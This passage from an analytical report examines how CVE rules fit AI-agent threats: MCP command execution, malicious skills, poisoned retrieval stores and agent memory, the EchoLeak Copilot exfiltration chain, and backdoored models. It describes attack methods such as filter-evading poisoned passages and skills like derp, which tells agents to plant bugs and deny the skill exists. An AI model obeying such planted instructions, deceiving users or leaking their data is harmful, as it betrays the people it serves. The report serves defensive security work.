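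OX first raised the issue in November 2025, according to Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026). OX says Anthropic called the behaviour "expected", declined to change the protocol and said developers were responsible for checking input.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* similarly states that the stdio transport "itself is not inherently vulnerable". It requires clients that offer one-click installation of local servers to show the exact command and get the user's approval before running it, and it recommends running the server in a sandbox. The protocol's *Security Policy* states that the SDK does not protect a client from a malicious server the client has started, or a server from a malicious client.

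That policy only partly answers OX, whose attacker is usually an outsider who can choose which program the client starts, rather than the client or server itself. The advice on one-click installation was also added later. A Model Context Protocol proposal acknowledged that the specification had not addressed clients that silently ran commands during such installations.

### One ID or many

Neither side frames its argument in terms of the CVE rules, so the last column of this table applies the rules to their positions.

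| Rule | Condition | What the CNA does | Result for the OX disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2.13, branch 1 | The products share the vulnerable code | Must not assign more than one ID | One ID for each SDK and the products that include it, if the flaw is that the SDK runs any command |
| 4.2.13, branch 2 | They do not share it | Should assign different IDs | One ID per product, if the flaw is in how each product accepts commands |
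| 4.2.13, branch 3 | The CNA is uncertain | Should assign different IDs | One ID per product |
| 4.2.14, branch 1 | A secure way to use the functionality or specification exists | Must assign an ID to each known vulnerable implementation | One ID per product, which follows from the maintainers' position |
| 4.2.14, branch 2 | No secure way exists | Must assign a single ID | One ID in total, which follows from OX's claim of a flaw in the protocol itself |
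| 4.2.14, branch 3 | The CNA is uncertain | Should assign different IDs | One ID per product |

Under rule 4.2.13 alone, a CNA couldn't assign the single ID that OX's account implies. OX reports the same behaviour in the official SDKs for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust. SDKs in different languages can follow the same design, but they don't normally share code, so each would need its own ID. To assign one ID for everything, a CNA would have to conclude under rule 4.2.14 that nobody can use the stdio transport securely.

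Flowise is the best argument for that conclusion. Its developers knew about the risk and tried to filter commands, but OX still bypassed the filter. OX argues that developers' improvised filters are not an adequate defense as long as the SDK will start any program. It proposed that the SDK accept only commands from a preset list, or at least make developers switch on a clearly labelled unsafe mode. One such change could protect many products whose developers have never heard of the problem.

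But this shows only that the insecure way is easy to choose. OX itself advises developers on two secure ways, which are to keep outsiders' input away from the command or to let users pick only from trusted commands configured in advance. OX also presents a fixed command as the intended use of the SDK. Three suppliers patched their products without a change to the protocol, which is good evidence that the flaws can be fixed independently. The fixes would also differ. Langflow needs to require a login, Letta needs to reject local servers that its interface doesn't offer, and Windsurf needs to ask before launching a new entry.

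Under the current rules, the maintainers have the better case about the count. Branch 1 of rule 4.2.14 applies, so CNAs were right to assign separate IDs. Even a CNA that couldn't tell whether a secure way exists should have done the same under branch 3. By contrast, a CNA that can't tell whether two flaws are independently fixable should assign one ID.

A CNA could still reasonably decide that running any command without warning is an insecure default in the SDKs, and assign them their own IDs in addition to those for the products. Anthropic would argue that developers know a function for starting programs will start whatever program it is given. Python's standard library has such a function too, and few people would call it a vulnerability. OX would reply that developers expect an MCP SDK to start MCP servers, not to run a command that deletes files and then report an error. The rules leave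 the CNA to judge how surprising the behaviour is to a typical developer.

Assigning an ID to each product has drawbacks for defenders. Rule 4.2.14 covers only *known* vulnerable implementations, so the number of IDs grows with the number of products that researchers examine and is a poor guide to how serious the underlying problem is. Someone who reads only the LiteLLM record may not realise that another product on the same network has the same weakness but no ID yet. CNAs can reduce this problem by explaining the connection in each record's description and linking to the related records, which the rules recommend when it would clarify an assignment (4.1.14).

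## Skills that carry harmful or careless instructions

Unlike an MCP server, a skill may contain only instructions and no program, but an agent that follows those instructions can still delete files or send passwords to a stranger.

### From a text file to an action

Suppose a user asks an agent to turn pictures into an animation. The agent finds a matching skill called "GIF Creator" and loads its instructions. The model reads them alongside the user's request and carries them out with whatever tools and permissions it already has. If the instructions call for a bundled script, the script normally runs with the user's privileges.

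In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated a skill that could silently download and run ransomware. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to illustrate what it calls the consent gap, in which the user approves a skill once, based on its description, and the approval covers everything the skill does afterwards.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes an installed skill as "part of the agent's effective program". This is a fair description, because the skill's text determines what the agent does next. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill can work without a conventional exploit, since the agent already has access to the user's files, command line and logged-in accounts. An ordinary software package can also run harmful code, but *skills registry threat models* (2026) notes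 that only a skill can both run such code and put instructions into the model's prompt.

A skill's effects are harder to predict than a program's, because a computer executes the same code the same way each time, whereas a model may overlook an instruction, refuse it, or read it differently late in a long conversation. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution risk* summarises a Noma Security paper on this difference. Defenders can log what an agent sends to an MCP tool and what comes back. With a skill, they can see that the agent loaded it and what the agent did later, but they can only guess which sentence led it to delete a file. A vulnerability record for a skill might therefore have to name the models that followed its instructions, as Amazon did for Kiro Web.

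One advantage of skills, according to Noma, is that they are usually static files that users update by hand, so an attacker can't swap their text as easily as a remote server's tool description. This protects copies already on a user's machine, but new copies are less safe. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that two large marketplaces, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, send the installer to GitHub instead of distributing the files themselves. If a developer renames their GitHub account, someone else may be able to register the old name and offer a different skill at the same address. The study found 121 skills exposed this way, all in seven abandoned repositories.

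### Careless authors and malicious ones

Liu, Wang and colleagues reproduce a careless setup script from a real skill. The script checks whether it can get administrator rights without a password, then downloads a second script from the internet and runs it as administrator. The skill's author probably wanted to save users some typing. But anyone who gains control of the second script also gains control of every machine that runs the setup script. The skill's author could fix this by bundling the second script with the skill and running it without administrator rights.

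Other careless skills ask for more permissions than they need, or contain the author's passwords and keys. Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 such credentials that still worked, for services including NVIDIA's and ElevenLabs'. The author is most at risk, because a stranger can run up charges on the account. The author has to cancel the key, because older copies of the skill still contain it even after a corrected version is published.

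*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious skill called math-calculator that opens a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker type commands on the user's machine. Another handles email and secretly copies every message to an attacker. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from the marketplace ClawHub, and 607 of them required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. It concludes that most of these attacks are familiar abuse of software supply chains in a new setting.

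The word "vulnerability" suits the setup script because its author made a mistake that someone else could exploit. The author would presumably want to correct it. Math-calculator's author is the attacker, and the skill already does what they wanted, so no corrected version will appear. "Malware" is a better word for it, and the remedy is to remove it. When Liu, Chen and colleagues reported 157 malicious skills, the marketplaces removed all of them. Anyone who had run one would also need to change the passwords it could have read, and they would not learn this from an instruction to upgrade.

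A list that mixes harmful and careless skills without labels misleads people about how to respond. A researcher who finds a careless skill should normally tell the author privately and allow time for a fix. Doing the same with math-calculator would warn the attacker who wrote it while users remained exposed.

Vulnerability counts also don't mean much for malicious skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues labelled 632 "vulnerabilities" in their 157 malicious skills, or about four each. This is useful for studying attackers' techniques but would make a poor catalogue. Under the CVE program's test of independent fixes, each skill would need only one entry, because nobody would remove the password theft from a skill and leave the reverse shell in place. Even that may be too many, since a single actor produced 54.1 percent of the 157, mostly by using a template to imitate well-known brands.

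Liu, Wang and colleagues defend listing malicious and careless skills together because both endanger users, whatever the author intended. Intent is also hard to establish: when they reviewed their 87 highest-risk skills by hand, they found clear signs of malice in only 23. An administrator deciding what to block may reasonably not care whether the other 64 were malicious. This justifies sending the same alert about both kinds, but a catalogue can do that and still record whether the author's intent was malicious, innocent or unknown.

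The CVE list already includes a small amount of malicious code alongside accidental flaws. For about 90 minutes in April 2026, the npm registry offered a version of Bitwarden's command-line password manager that stole credentials. Bitwarden gave that version a CVE ID about nine days later, according to CSO Online's *Why some security fixes never reach your vulnerability dashboard* (2026). The CVE rules allow IDs for hijacked products like this one, but not for skills like math-calculator that were malicious from the start.

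### Measuring 31,132 skills

*Agent Skills in the Wild* is the source of the often-repeated figure that 26.1 percent of skills contain at least one vulnerability. Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025, about two months after skills appeared in Anthropic's Claude Code. They removed duplicates, very short skills, skills not in English and skills whose repositories had disappeared, which left 31,132. The skills with missing repositories may have been worse than average, because marketplaces and skill authors tend to remove malicious ones.

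The 14 patterns come from a close reading of 500 skills and are grouped into four categories. A skill can appear in more than one row.

| Category | Patterns | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Overriding instructions; hidden instructions; commands to send data out; subtle steering of the agent's decisions | 0.7% |
| Data exfiltration | Sending data to outside addresses; collecting environment variables; searching for sensitive files; leaking the conversation | 13.3% |
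| Privilege escalation | Excessive permissions; running as administrator; reading stored credentials | 11.8% |
| Supply chain | Dependencies without a fixed version; downloading and running outside scripts; obfuscated code | 7.4% |

Their tool, SkillScan, works in two stages. In the first, one scanner searches the instructions and scripts for suspicious phrases and commands, while a second, the open-source library LLM Guard, looks for signs such as invisible characters and manipulative language. A finding from either scanner made a skill a candidate, which produced 12,847 candidates. In the second stage, a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read each candidate in full and classified it as vulnerable or not. Overturning a finding from the first scanner required more confidence than confirming one, because Liu, Wang and colleagues preferred false alarms to missed flaws. This left 8,126 flagged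 skills.

To measure SkillScan's accuracy, two security researchers labelled 200 other skills by hand and judged 63 vulnerable. SkillScan flagged 60 of the 200, 52 of them correctly, a precision of 86.7 percent. It missed 11 of the 63 vulnerable skills, a recall of 82.5 percent. Allowing for these errors and for variation in the model's answers, the estimated share of vulnerable skills is between 23 and 30 percent.

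These are respectable results for an automated tool, but the researchers who labelled the test set used the same 14 patterns. The test therefore measures how well SkillScan finds the patterns, not how often an attacker could exploit them. Liu, Wang and colleagues checked for exploitable behaviour in only 25 skills, all high-confidence findings, and confirmed it in 72 percent.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also define "vulnerability" broadly, to include malicious code, insecure code and anything that could enable harm, because the tool can't reliably distinguish them. Almost half of the flagged skills (12.8 percent of the whole sample) had only low-severity patterns, such as a dependency without a fixed version. Another 8.1 percent of the sample had medium-severity patterns, and 5.2 percent had high-severity patterns, which the researchers consider strong signs of malice.

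Even findings in the top severity tier need careful interpretation, because severity depends only on the pattern. For example, collecting environment variables is rated high, but developers routinely keep API keys in them. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of research skills, reports that a different scanner repeatedly raised false alarms about skills that read their own key and contacted their own service. SkillScan's second stage should filter out some false alarms of this kind, but probably not all.

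#### What the odds ratio means

SkillScan flagged 40.6 percent of skills with scripts and 24.2 percent of those without, so a skill with scripts was about 1.7 times as likely to be flagged. Liu, Wang and colleagues overstate the difference when they describe skills with scripts as 2.12 times more likely to be vulnerable. Their figure is an odds ratio, where odds are the number of flagged skills divided by the number of unflagged ones, and it exceeds the ratio of probabilities when an outcome is this common. Some of the gap may also arise because a skill with more code gives a pattern-matching scanner more to match.

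The odds ratio could also mislead a reviewer who has time to check only skills with scripts. Such skills made up 11.5 percent of the sample, so roughly four in five flagged skills had no scripts. Since prompt injection was rare, most of these skills must have been flagged for something else in their text, such as a command for the agent to run. Liu, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in malicious skills, with 84.2 percent of their 632 labelled items in SKILL.md files and only 8.5 percent in executable code.

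#### Security tools and false alarms

Liu, Wang and colleagues warn that security skills inflate their count. A skill for penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems, has to look for credentials and sensitive files. SkillScan flagged 67.4 percent of the security skills in a sample sorted by purpose. Of 60 flagged skills reviewed by hand, 68.3 percent behaved like legitimate tools, which lowers the category's rate to about 21.4 percent.

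The warning is right, but leaving out security tools lowers the headline figure only from 26.1 to 24.8 percent. The paper also describes the corrected 21.4 percent as above the average for all skills, but it is below that average, which is 26.1 percent. The two figures aren't comparable anyway, because no one applied the same correction to the other categories. Email skills and backup tools also have legitimate reasons to send data elsewhere, so a manual review would probably have lowered their rates too.

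Later work suggests that confirmed malicious skills make up far less than 5.2 percent of the total. Liu, Chen and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the first, collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces a month later. They ran the 4,287 most suspicious in isolated environments containing fake credentials and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 percent of all the skills collected. This is a lower bound, because many of the rejected candidates contained triggers that a 60-second test didn't set off. But even if all 4,287 had been malicious, the share would have been 4.4 percent.

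Two other studies found a similar gap. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, reported a critical security issue in 13.4 percent of 3,984 skills but confirmed only 76 malicious payloads. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged, compared each skill with the GitHub project around it, and found that only 15 still looked suspicious. This method will miss some malicious skills because an attacker can build a convincing project around one, but it would have to miss a great many for the true rate to be near what the scanners implied.

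### Derp and ClawSwarm

A CSO Online article uses two skills cases to argue that the CVE system can't handle this kind of threat. Its author works at Manifold Security and investigated the second case, ClawSwarm, there, so the article is a first-hand account of that case, not an independent check.

The first case is derp, evidently a prank skill, which skills.sh's *Derp* reproduces in full under the title "The Skill Issue Simulator". It instructs the agent to put at least two or three bugs in every file it writes. When the user complains, the agent must fix the reported bug, add one or two new ones elsewhere and blame the user's setup. It must also deny that the skill exists. The listing recorded nine installations a week.

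ClawSwarm is a campaign of 30 skills from one author on ClawHub. They include Cron Helper, with 903 downloads, and Agent Security, with 685. According to CSO Online, the skills do their advertised jobs but also quietly enrol the agent in an outside network. The agent registers with a server, reports its capabilities, creates a cryptocurrency wallet, stores credentials on disk and checks for tasks every four hours.

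CSO Online claims that a CVE record would have "nothing to point at" in derp. In fact, a CNA could fill in several fields for both cases:

| Field | Derp | ClawSwarm |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The skill in the GitHub repository bigboggy/derp | Each of the 30 skills, by name and author |
| Version | The listing has no version number, but a record could cite a particular commit in the repository | ClawHub displays version numbers, but the server can send new tasks without a new version |
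| Fix | None, short of deleting the skill | Ask the user before enrolling the agent and before acting on a remote task |
| Security impact | Loss of integrity in the user's code | An outsider can direct the agent and learn what it is able to do |

The derp skill can do more serious harm than wasting time. One of the bugs it gives agents to imitate is in a to-do list program, where deleting one item also deletes every item after it. An agent that wrote this bug into a working program could destroy data, which users don't agree to when they ask for code. However, CSO Online reports no test of how often agents obey the skill, and some models may refuse to lie about it.

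The main obstacle to getting a CVE ID for derp is that a CNA would probably treat it as malicious code. Its most likely victim is someone whose colleague already had access to the machine and installed it as a joke. An investigator should check the installed files, because the agent has instructions to deny everything.

ClawSwarm is harder to classify. CSO Online doesn't consider the skills malware "in any traditional sense", because they work and their network calls are documented. But *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) lists enrolling an agent with an outside command server among the goals of malicious skills. The better test is whether the user agreed to the enrollment. ClawHub's *ClawSwarm* page lists a skill, version 2.0.0, that openly offers to register the agent to earn cryptocurrency. Someone who installs that skill can expect to join a network,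 unlike someone who installs Cron Helper for help with scheduled jobs.

Consent to join doesn't remove all the risk. ClawHub's security audit of the openly labelled skill flags that the agent must repeatedly obey remote instructions that can change. Even if the skill's author is honest, anyone who takes over the server could send commands to every enrolled agent. This is an ordinary weakness with an obvious fix. A CNA that accepted the author's good faith could assign it a CVE ID, and all 30 skills would share that ID if they shared the same vulnerable code. A CNA that concluded the author meant harm from the start would have to refuse to assign one.

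An ID would also be easy to evade. CSO Online points out that if ClawHub removed the campaign, the same instructions could return within a week under another author and file name. A record that named Cron Helper would not match the new copy, so the article recommends identifying skills by their behaviour.

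## Flaws in knowledge bases, memory, system prompts and models

People write skills for agents, but they usually write knowledge base documents for colleagues or customers, and an agent finds them later through a search. If a document is false or contains hidden instructions, the agent can do harm even though the search software and the model both work as intended. Memory, system prompts and model weights pose a similar problem for anyone cataloguing vulnerabilities, because the flaw can lie entirely in data.

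### How a planted document reaches the model

Suppose a company's assistant answers employees' questions about expenses from a store of internal documents, and an attacker plants a document there to make it give out a false address for receipts. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from conventional data poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model by tampering with its training data. Planting a document leaves the model unchanged, so the assistant should answer correctly again once someone deletes the document.

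The process begins with ingestion, when the software collects documents from sources such as shared drives, wikis and mailboxes, and splits them into passages. An attacker only needs a way to add a document, and a mailbox is the easiest target because anyone can send an email. Access controls can also fail at this stage if the software copies files from a restricted folder without the list of people allowed to read them.

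An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects have similar vectors. A planted passage does no harm at this stage, but its wording determines which questions it will match. The vector does not record who wrote the passage or who may read it, so the software has to store those details separately.

Retrieval happens when an employee asks a question. The software embeds the question *q* and compares it with each passage *d*, commonly by cosine similarity:

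sim(*q*, *d*) = (E(*q*) · E(*d*)) / (‖E(*q*)‖ ‖E(*d*)‖)

E is the embedding model, and a higher value means a closer match. The software returns the *k* best matches, and a planted passage has an effect only if it is among them. If the software doesn't check permissions at this step, an employee may see confidential text, which is an ordinary access-control bug. Even a perfect check doesn't stop the planted passage, because the employee is allowed to read it and permissions don't limit whose documents may influence an answer.

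In the last step, generation, the software adds the passages to the prompt and the model writes its answer. The model may repeat a false statement from a passage or act on an instruction hidden in it. The same context may also contain a stranger's email and a confidential file, which file permissions no longer separate.

Retrieval is the main obstacle for an attacker who wants to plant instructions. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, searched 11 standard document collections with natural questions, and the searches never returned ordinary malicious text because genuine documents matched better. They then added a short prefix, sometimes only ten tokens long, to the malicious text to raise its similarity score. They found this prefix by sampling random token sequences, keeping the highest-scoring ones and sampling again from the tokens in those. The method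 required no knowledge of the stored documents, only queries to the embedding model, and cost as little as $0.21 per target question.

With the prefix, retrieval succeeded almost every time. In one test, a single planted email caused a group of GPT-4o agents to send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, in over 80 percent of attempts. GPT-4o is an old model, so that figure doesn't reliably predict how current agents would behave. The retrieval result is more likely to hold for them because it doesn't depend on which model writes the answer.

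### Five planted passages among five million

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Doubt*, planted falsehoods in a collection of 5,233,329 Wikipedia passages. They took 100 questions from the HotpotQA benchmark, chose a wrong answer to each and had a language model write five passages supporting it. They added all 500 passages to the same collection, where these made up about one passage in 10,000. An attack counted as a success only if the response contained the wrong answer and left out the right one. Without a defense, the attack succeeded for 90 to 92 percent of questions, depending on which of three open models wrote the response.

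The test conditions favoured the attacker. The software retrieved five passages per question, so the planted ones could fill all five places and exclude accurate ones. The attacker also knew the exact question in advance. Still, the attack succeeded 52.8 percent of the time with only two planted passages, compared with 64.7 percent with five, averaged over two datasets and all the defended and undefended systems. Chen and colleagues tested no proprietary models.

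The method is mainly meant to get past filters. One filter, TrustRAG, groups retrieved passages by similarity and discards suspicious clusters, which works well against an attacker who repeats the same claim five times. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote four supporting passages in different styles, and a fifth that cast doubt on the evidence for the right answer without naming that answer. Against TrustRAG, an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, succeeded for 2 to 3 percent of questions, while the new one succeeded for 20 to 39 percent. Another filter, RAGDefender, hardly helped, and the new attack succeeded for 87 to 93 percent of questions.

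Without a defense, a much cruder attack did almost as well. Plain false passages, with nothing added to help the search find them, succeeded for 85 to 90 percent of the HotpotQA questions. This seems to contradict Chang and colleagues, whose searches never returned ordinary malicious text. The results probably differ because a false statement about a subject resembles a question about it, while an order to send out login keys does not. The crude attack was less effective on the other dataset, Natural Questions, where it fooled the Llama model on only 38 percent of questions.

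A larger collection offers only a little protection against planted documents. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), they reached the top ten results 86.4 percent of the time in a collection of 100,000 passages and 74.2 percent of the time in one of 21 million. Small specialised stores are more exposed. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes a store of policy rules in which one planted rule, 1.6 percent of the total, reached the model in about 85 percent of prompts. These rates don't measure how often planted text changes the model's answer.

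Planted passages would be as hard to catalogue by fingerprint as poisoned tool descriptions, because a fingerprint of one of Chen and colleagues' five passages would not match the other four.

### Memory that outlasts the attack

With memory, the agent or a separate program decides what to store. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe an attack that begins when a user asks an agent to read a document. Hidden text in the document gets the agent to save a false note about the user, for instance that they always want exported files uploaded to a certain address. In a later conversation, the software retrieves the note and the model acts on it, although the document is no longer in the context and the attacker has done nothing further. The overall success rate is a product:

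P(success) = P(write) × P(retrieve, given write) × P(use, given retrieve)

The attack's success in storing false notes depended heavily on the model. It stored them in up to 99.8 percent of tests on GPT-5.5 and 95 percent on Kimi-K2.6, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the false note in only 15 of the 200 cases designed to influence later actions. Once the software had retrieved a note, models took the attacker's intended action in 60 to 89 percent of tests that involved actions. When a separate program managed the memory, the end-to-end success rate for attacks on conversational behaviour was 41.0 to 73.9 percent.

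The design of the memory software also affects how vulnerable an agent is. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, and finds Hermes substantially more vulnerable. Hermes copies its saved notes into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw looks them up only when the agent calls a search tool. Hermes also has a more permissive policy on what to save. Its developers could change both behaviors in a new release, so a CNA could name them as flaws in Hermes even though the false note itself belongs to one user.

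Removing poisoned text from an agent's memory can take more than deleting one note. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) planted a single piece of poisoned text in agents with five different memory systems and found all five susceptible, to very different degrees. In some cases the agent acted on the false note and then saved a record of what it had done, which created a second poisoned note. Deleting only the original would leave the second note in place, so advice on a memory flaw should tell users to check later notes as well.

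### System prompts

A system prompt can contain something that doesn't belong there, such as a password, which a user could get the model to repeat. It can also contain bad instructions. An online shop might tell its agent to refund any customer who says a manager approved it, and the agent would give money away by following that instruction. The shop can fix this by editing the prompt, but a leaked password also has to be changed.

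A vulnerability record can list the software version that contains a faulty prompt if the prompt comes with software that customers install. A prompt that a company wrote for an assistant used only by its own staff has no public version to list.

### Private data and rule 4.2.10

This difference matters because, in rule 4.2.10, the CVE Program recommends against assigning IDs for products that were never public. A product that was once public still qualifies after its supplier withdraws it.

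The table applies the rules to five hypothetical flaws. No CNA has ruled on these examples.

| Flaw | Is there a supplier and a version? | Who has to act? | CVE ID? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search library returns passages that the user has no permission to read | Yes | Everyone who installed the library | Yes |
| A memory add-on saves instructions from web pages as the user's own preferences | Yes | Everyone who installed the add-on | Often, if the CNA finds a missing safeguard |
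| Someone plants a false expenses policy in one company's document store | No | That company | No |
| A web page plants a false note in one person's memory store | No | That person | No |
| An attacker alters a document in a public dataset that companies download for their assistants | Yes, if the publisher numbers its releases | Everyone who downloaded that release | Possibly |

The rule makes sense for the false expenses policy, because only the company can delete it from its store, and a public record might reveal confidential text or alert the attacker. The company needs to investigate internally who added the document, which answers used it and whether anyone acted on them. Rule 4.2.2.2, however, recommends disclosure and an ID when people other than the CNA or supplier have to act or assess the risk, as they would with the search library.

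The online shop's refund agent is a less clear case, because its system prompt is private but anyone can use the agent. Rule 4.2.10 refers to the availability of the product, not of each part, so a private prompt isn't a reason to refuse an ID for a public service. The CNA would still have to decide whether an assistant on one shop's website is a product.

An attacker might also send the same poisoned document to a thousand companies. Their stores would remain private, but the companies could respond much as they do to phishing, by sharing the sender's address and samples of the text.

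A catalogue could instead describe types of attack. *Agentic Vulnerability Enumeration (AVE) Records*, published by the security company Bawbel, has one entry for prompt injection through retrieval (AVE-2026-00016) and another for memory poisoning (AVE-2026-00019). Developers can use such entries as reminders of what to test, but the entries don't identify the specific document an administrator needs to delete.

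### EchoLeak

A retrieval attack can still lead to a CVE ID if it exposes a flaw in a public product. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and Teams messages. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal some of this material by sending one email, an attack they named EchoLeak.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how an outsider's email got instructions into Copilot. The instructions read as if they were for the email's human recipient, which got them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. The email was also long, with sections on many common workplace subjects, so that the software would probably split it into passages that matched many different questions. When an employee later asked about one of these subjects, Copilot retrieved the outsider's text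 along with internal material.

The instructions then told the model to put the most sensitive information it could see into the web address of an image. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but it failed to recognise a less common way of writing them. The employee's browser would automatically try to load the image, which would send the information out. A browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites, so Aim Labs routed the request through an approved Microsoft Teams address, which passed it on to the attacker's server. The employee had to ask Copilot a question but didn't have to click anything.

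Text from outside the company could direct what Copilot's model did with information from inside it. Copilot never exceeded the employee's permissions, since the employee was allowed to read both the email and the files. Ravia calls the failure an "LLM scope violation" and compares it to a program with few privileges using a more privileged one to reach protected data.

Microsoft reserved CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw in Copilot on 9 April 2025, fixed the service in May and published the record on 11 June. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft told customers they didn't need to do anything because it had made the change on its own servers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record, has a dash instead of a version number and carries the tag for hosted services. CISA reported no known exploitation. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 and NVD scored it 7.5, partly because only Microsoft judged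 that the damage could extend beyond Copilot.

Microsoft's one-sentence description mentions "Ai command injection" but gives no details of the fix. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft began to strip the less common links and embedded images from outside content before Copilot reads it. The paper also mentions reports of new options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. Both changes affect the product around the model. The malicious email neither has nor needs its own identifier.

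It is debatable whether one CVE ID was enough. Ravia counts three vulnerabilities in the main attack. Getting past the injection filter probably wouldn't qualify under the current rules, because such filters are inherently imperfect. But Microsoft could have corrected the link removal without closing the route through Teams, or vice versa, which suggests two independently fixable flaws. In Microsoft's favour, rule 4.1.10 recommends a single determination when several conditions cause a vulnerability only in combination. With a single ID, however, an outsider can't tell from the record whether Microsoft fixed both flaws.

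### The case against CVE IDs for models

Microsoft named Copilot as the affected product, not the OpenAI model inside it. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CNAs should generally name the affected framework or application rather than the model. A framework here is the software that loads a model's weights and runs them.

NVIDIA's clearest example is the deserialization bug, in which loading a saved model runs code hidden in the file. Converting the weights to a safer format or switching to another framework removes the danger without changing the weights, so NVIDIA concludes that any CVE ID should be assigned to the framework.

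It applies similar reasoning to attacks on a model's ordinary behaviour. An attacker may copy a model by sending it huge numbers of queries, or get it to repeat private records from its training data. In both cases, NVIDIA says, the model is doing normal inference (turning inputs into outputs), and the application should have limited access or monitored the queries. It proposes that anyone considering a CVE ID for a model ask two questions:

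1. Has the model failed at its intended inference in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific enough to this model for an ID to help users find and fix it, or would the ID only restate an attack that works on all models?

NVIDIA expects the answer to both to be no in almost all cases. Its analogy is blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a secret from a database one bit at a time through a series of queries. The database answers every query correctly, and the fault lies in the application that let the attacker's queries through.

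The analogy fits EchoLeak well, but it has limits. SQL injection can be fully prevented, but David C argues that prompt injection can't, so even a careful application developer is left with a model that sometimes acts on injected text. Databases also receive CVE IDs for their own bugs, so the analogy doesn't show that models should never receive them.

NVIDIA also reads the CVE definition too narrowly. It says that bias, memorisation and susceptibility to crafted inputs aren't vulnerabilities because they are statistical behaviours. But the definition also covers behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy. NVIDIA adds that CVE IDs are for fixable weaknesses, but the rules don't require a fix. Its stronger argument is about usefulness, the subject of the second question.

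### When the model is the only part a user can replace

Suppose a hospital downloads a model's weights and runs them in a framework that has no bugs. Version 1.0 of the model has a flaw that version 1.1 doesn't. Replacing the weights may be the hospital's only remedy, and a CVE record that listed the framework as the affected product would lead the hospital's staff to update the wrong software. Version 1.0 is also easy to identify, because it is a particular file with a publisher, a name and a fingerprint. Amazon had less identifying information for Kiro Web and had to give a range of dates. Rule 4.2.2.2 also supports assigning a CVE ID to the model's flaw, since people other than the supplier have to act.

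The memory experiments partly support this argument, because a user who switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 would probably have been much safer from false notes. But Sonnet 4.6 still stored some of the notes, so a CNA would have to decide what failure rate makes a model "affected". The argument is weaker still for hosted models, which a supplier can change without announcing it.

NVIDIA's position is strongest in a case like this hypothetical jailbreak. A user asks version 1.0 of a chat model to play a locksmith in a story, and the model gives instructions that its developer trained it not to give. NVIDIA would answer no to the first question because the model applied its parameters as trained, and probably no to the second because similar prompts often work on other models.

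The hospital's argument doesn't help much here. Version 1.1 might refuse the locksmith story and still accept one about a burglar, so a record listing 1.1 as fixed would give false reassurance. The case for an ID would be stronger if one odd string disabled every refusal in version 1.0 and had no effect on any other model, and if the supplier treated those refusals as a security boundary. A CNA could then describe a specific flaw, and replacing the model would remove it.

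A backdoored coding model might write safe programs until a prompt contains a certain phrase, and then add a hidden way in for an attacker. NVIDIA's usual defense, that the model applies its parameters as trained, is as true of this model as of the jailbroken one. NVIDIA's first question therefore can't distinguish the two cases unless "intended inference" means what the honest supplier or the user intended, in which case the backdoored model has clearly failed. The second question distinguishes them easily, because the backdoor is in one set of weights, an ID would help users find that set, and the remedy is to replace it. An application developer can't reliably filter out the phrase without knowing what it is.

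NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately backdoored models. It says these may warrant tracking at the CVE level, though it thinks checking where data and weights came from is often a better answer. Supporters of the hospital's argument would agree about assigning an ID, so the two sides disagree less about backdoors than about other issues.

The CVE rules are stricter than either side. As with hijacked skills, whether a malicious model can get an ID depends on its history. A CNA may assign an ID if an outsider poisoned an honest supplier's training data or tampered with its weights, but not if the attacker trained the model and published it under a reassuring name, at least if weights count as code.

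A record would also need to identify the right file. Developers often adapt a published model by training it further, which changes its fingerprint but may leave the backdoor intact. They also share adapters, small files of extra weights that change how a base model behaves. Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database* summarises research on Z-PEFT, a tool that looks for backdoors in adapters. Its developers evaluated it on a benchmark of 13,300 adapters. If the backdoor is in an adapter, the record should name that adapter so that the user can remove it and keep the base model. Removing an adapter does not remove a backdoor in the base model.

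## What existing advisories record and what they omit

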